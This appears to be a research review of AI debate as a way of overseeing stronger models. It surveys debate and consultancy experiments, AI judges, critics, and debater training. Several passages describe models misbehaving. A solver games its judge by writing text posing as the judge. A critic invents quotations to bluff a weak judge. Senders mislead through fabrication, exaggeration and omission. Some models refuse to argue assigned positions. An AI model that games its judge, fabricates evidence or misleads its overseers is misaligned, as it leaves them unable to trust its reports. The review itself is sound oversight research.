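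In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which a weaker model judged stronger ones but had the same information. Debate's advantage in accuracy over consultancy was smaller than when passages were hidden from the judge, and judges weren't consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

Consultancy is also easy to beat. In most of these experiments the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that when people played the consultant, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. If debate beats consultancy, either debate helped the judge or the consultant harmed her, and we need to know her accuracy without advice to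 tell which.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured that baseline by asking each judge for an answer before and after the arguments. Their 68 judges assessed true-or-false claims about COVID-19, such as that home-made masks filter less well than surgical ones. Half accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical of it. GPT-4o argued both sides for three rounds, citing sources the researchers supplied, and the judges could ask questions.

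Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy under consultancy barely changed, going from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 per cent, which the abstract reports as an improvement. Debate itself raised these judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, and the rest of the lead came mostly from consultancy lowering it by 7.5 points. Debate raised the sceptics' accuracy by 7 points, so it helped both groups about equally. Consultancy also helped the sceptics, and debate's lead over it in that group wasn't statistically significant.

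In the published figures, judges' accuracy rose from 62 to 84 per cent when a lone consultant argued for the truth and fell from 61 to 37 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. The loss was slightly larger than the gain, so on average judges would have done slightly better to ignore the consultant, as they should with a lone advocate according to the theory.

Accuracy rose with two debaters, so the true side had some advantage. This may have been its sources, since the debater with the true answer probably had better ones to cite. The experiment is a weaker test of whether debate overcomes prejudice, because the sceptics' general views seem to have had little effect on their answers to these claims. They started out almost as accurate as the other judges (62 per cent compared with 64).

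### Debates with nothing to look up

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied debates that were closer to cheap talk, because the judges had no hidden passage to ask about and no verified quotations. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, so the two were equally able, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed.

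After reading a debate, judges were right 57.6 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 per cent before. In a separate group that heard a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The first result is weaker than it looks, because the judges' final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is only slightly better than a coin toss. They began below 50 per cent, presumably because many of them held false beliefs. A debate that taught them nothing but left them completely unsure would have raised their accuracy to 50 per cent, and that rise alone is more than half of the gain. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right at the end, and 92 coin tosses would produce at least 53 heads about 9 per cent of the time.

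Two other groups, who read debates of the same kind, provide better evidence. Before they discussed the debates, accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent in one group and from 50 to 54 per cent in the other. Neither gain was significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. But across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48 to about 59 per cent, which doubt alone can't explain. So people seem to have learned something from two AI systems whose claims they couldn't look up.

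It is less certain that debate beat consultancy. The two groups started from different levels, and the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The main results show that one group's change was significant and the other's wasn't, which is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the two changes.

When Carro and colleagues took a vote among small groups of people who had read the debates, the groups' accuracy rose from 43 to 63 per cent, or from 46 to 65 per cent when confident judges' votes counted for more. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards added almost nothing.

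### Why AI judges gained less

For AI debate to supervise many answers cheaply, the judge will often have to be another model. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. The table shows six of these models, and an asterisk marks a change that isn't statistically significant.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0%* |
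| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0%* |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Most of these judges already knew the answer, probably from their training data, so a debate could do little to improve their accuracy but could lower it a lot. Gemma, a small model, ended up about as accurate as a coin toss.

Carro and colleagues also told some AI judges to start from a false belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent after it. When it started from a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent. The debate seems to have pushed it slightly further towards the belief it started with. But the researchers had told it both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so it may have been following the first instruction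 more closely than the second.

### Can today's models argue well for a falsehood?

The imitation argument requires debaters who lie skilfully, and current models may lie poorly because developers train them to be truthful. Carro and colleagues had to tell each debater to keep to one line of reasoning, because the two might otherwise have moved towards the same position in different words. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, mention earlier work in which models often refused to argue for incorrect answers.

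If models are bad at defending falsehoods, judges could gain from debate now and lose that gain once training made the models better at it. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a related experiment in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when they reworded the question. The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against the views they had given. All four won more often when defending their own view.

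This could mean that insincere arguments are less convincing, which would support the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It could also be that a debater defending its own view was often defending the judge's view too. The judge, another language model, chose the same side of a question in about 85 per cent of debates, whichever models were arguing, and models trained on similar text probably tend to agree with each other.

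A second test points the other way. Another model compared single arguments that a debater had written for and against its own view, and rated those against the debater's view as clearer and more relevant. Since the questions had no right answers, neither test can show how accurate a judge would be. The tests don't settle whether current models argue worse for falsehoods, and so whether the gains from debate will last.

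When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models, so in the later experiment both debaters wrote their speeches at the same time.

### A critic that is free to agree

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, one copy of a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy, the critic, could agree or object, so neither copy had to argue for an answer it thought wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, which they call open consultancy, a consultant argued only for its own solution, with no critic.

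The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, so it could in principle check everything.

A judge that approves every solution looks accurate if most solutions are right. Elasky and colleagues therefore averaged two scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all is 70 per cent accurate but averages only 41 out of 100, because it scores zero for recognising wrong ones.

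The table shows how much the critic raised this score. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done some checking itself. An asterisk marks a difference that isn't significant.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
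| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4* | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2* | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. For a programming problem, a useful critic might name an input on which the program gives the wrong output, and a judge can work through that case without knowing how to write the program.

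With five pairings, we can't separate these two conditions from each other or from the general ability of the models. The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the instructions. With simpler instructions, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

A more serious limit is that the experiment did not reward the critic for misleading the judge. In the successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's own score at classifying solutions, which is about what the judge would have scored by copying the critic's verdicts. The transcripts suggest that the judge did its own checking, but from the scores alone we can't rule out that it trusted an honest critic, or tell how it would cope with a dishonest one.

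Further rounds rarely changed the verdict. Judges that saw only the opening statements agreed with judges that saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. The protocols with guarantees use many rounds to narrow a dispute down to one small step, and these debates don't seem to have done that.

### Letting the two sides settle it themselves

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with a format that let the two AI systems change their answers. They used difficult, mostly specialist-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers, at least one of them correct. In the debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In the other format, the models looked for the precise point on which they disagreed, and each could switch to the other's answer.

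Weak judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time after debates and 62.1 per cent after the cooperative discussions. After debates, they were no more accurate than if they had picked between the two answers at random, as cheap-talk theory predicts when the judge can't follow the argument well enough to check it.

The cooperative method doesn't require the judge to understand much more. Suppose the two models end up agreeing on the right answer in 45 per cent of cases, agreeing on the wrong one in 20 per cent and still disagreeing in 35 per cent. A judge that accepts every agreement and tosses a coin otherwise is right

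45 + ½ × 35 = 62.5 per cent

of the time, without assessing a single argument. The experts have done the work, so the judge depends on their good intentions. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest, and say that a dishonest model would harm both methods similarly. That seems too generous to the cooperative one. In a debate, the honest model at least has to keep objecting, whereas in a cooperative discussion a persuasive liar could win it over, and the judge would then hear no objection at all.

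### AI systems that choose what to leave out

Checking a claim usually takes time or money, so a judge has to decide which claims are worth checking. Mahmud and colleagues studied this decision by having five models play tournaments of their game, MixTalk. The models took turns as sender and receiver in three settings: job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. The sender knows the facts and spends points on each claim it makes. The receiver can spend points to check some of the claims, and the sender loses points if a reliable check exposes a false one.

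In an insurance case, for example, the sender might report a genuine laboratory test, exaggerate the patient's symptoms and omit the risk factors. The receiver can confirm the test but not the severity of the symptoms. It might suspect that risk factors are missing but still approve too large a payment because it hasn't fully allowed for them.

Mahmud and colleagues distinguished three ways a sender can mislead a receiver: fabrication (misstating something the receiver could check), exaggeration (which concerns claims it can't check), and omission. When they changed what the receiver could check, senders shifted among the three. Making more claims checkable therefore doesn't necessarily make an AI sender more honest, because it can mislead in another way. The models that were best at persuading were often not the best at resisting persuasion. Receivers improved when given written advice drawn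 from the most successful games.

Each of these games had only one sender, so they can't show what an opponent would add. An opposing AI system with access to the patient's file would have a strong incentive to mention the risk factors, but the receiver would then have two descriptions of the symptoms and couldn't check either.

### Training debaters to win

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, but most of the experiments above tested models without training them further. A model rewarded by a judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors, a behavior researchers call *reward hacking*.

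Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with fixed AI judges and no debate. The judges approved more and more answers, but the models' accuracy on new problems didn't detectably improve. One judge accepted a solution that was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model played both solver and critic, so the two sides were about equally able. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

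Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the solver's solutions contained text written as if it came from the judge or a critic. With a critic, this behaviour did not become common, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

The peak was also higher. It reached 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one. A third model, which the researchers rewarded only for answers that really were correct, reached 77.3 per cent. Debate therefore closed

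(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) = 45 per cent

of the gap between training with a fallible judge and training with the right answers. That is only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, and they seem right. When nobody knows the right answers, nobody can see when accuracy has started to fall, so nobody knows when to stop training.

However, the critic needed a word limit. In early trials without one, its objections grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will teach the players to exploit the judge unless something limits them. Limits of up to 150 words kept the critic from dominating, but they also make it hard to explain a subtle error.

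One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received no reward for agreeing. By then it behaved just like a critic told to attack. The honest critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment had no such reward, so their success may not hold under this kind of training.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often believed these claims, although it could have checked them against the solution and the problem. Being able to check a quotation helps only if the judge does so. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate again, even though its replies were full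 of capital letters and accusations.

To test debaters that started out deceptive, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The result is encouraging, but the test was mild, because a model told to deceive may stop more easily than one that has learned to deceive without being told to.

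Other training experiments have had mixed results. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that training debaters against each other on reading questions improved the judge's accuracy. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on easier mathematics. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the starting model in that experiment was already too good at the problems to gain much by honest means.

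They also tested the critic separately, this time using the right answers to set its reward. It learned to be accurate when it only had to say whether a solution was correct, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince a weaker judge of the true verdict.
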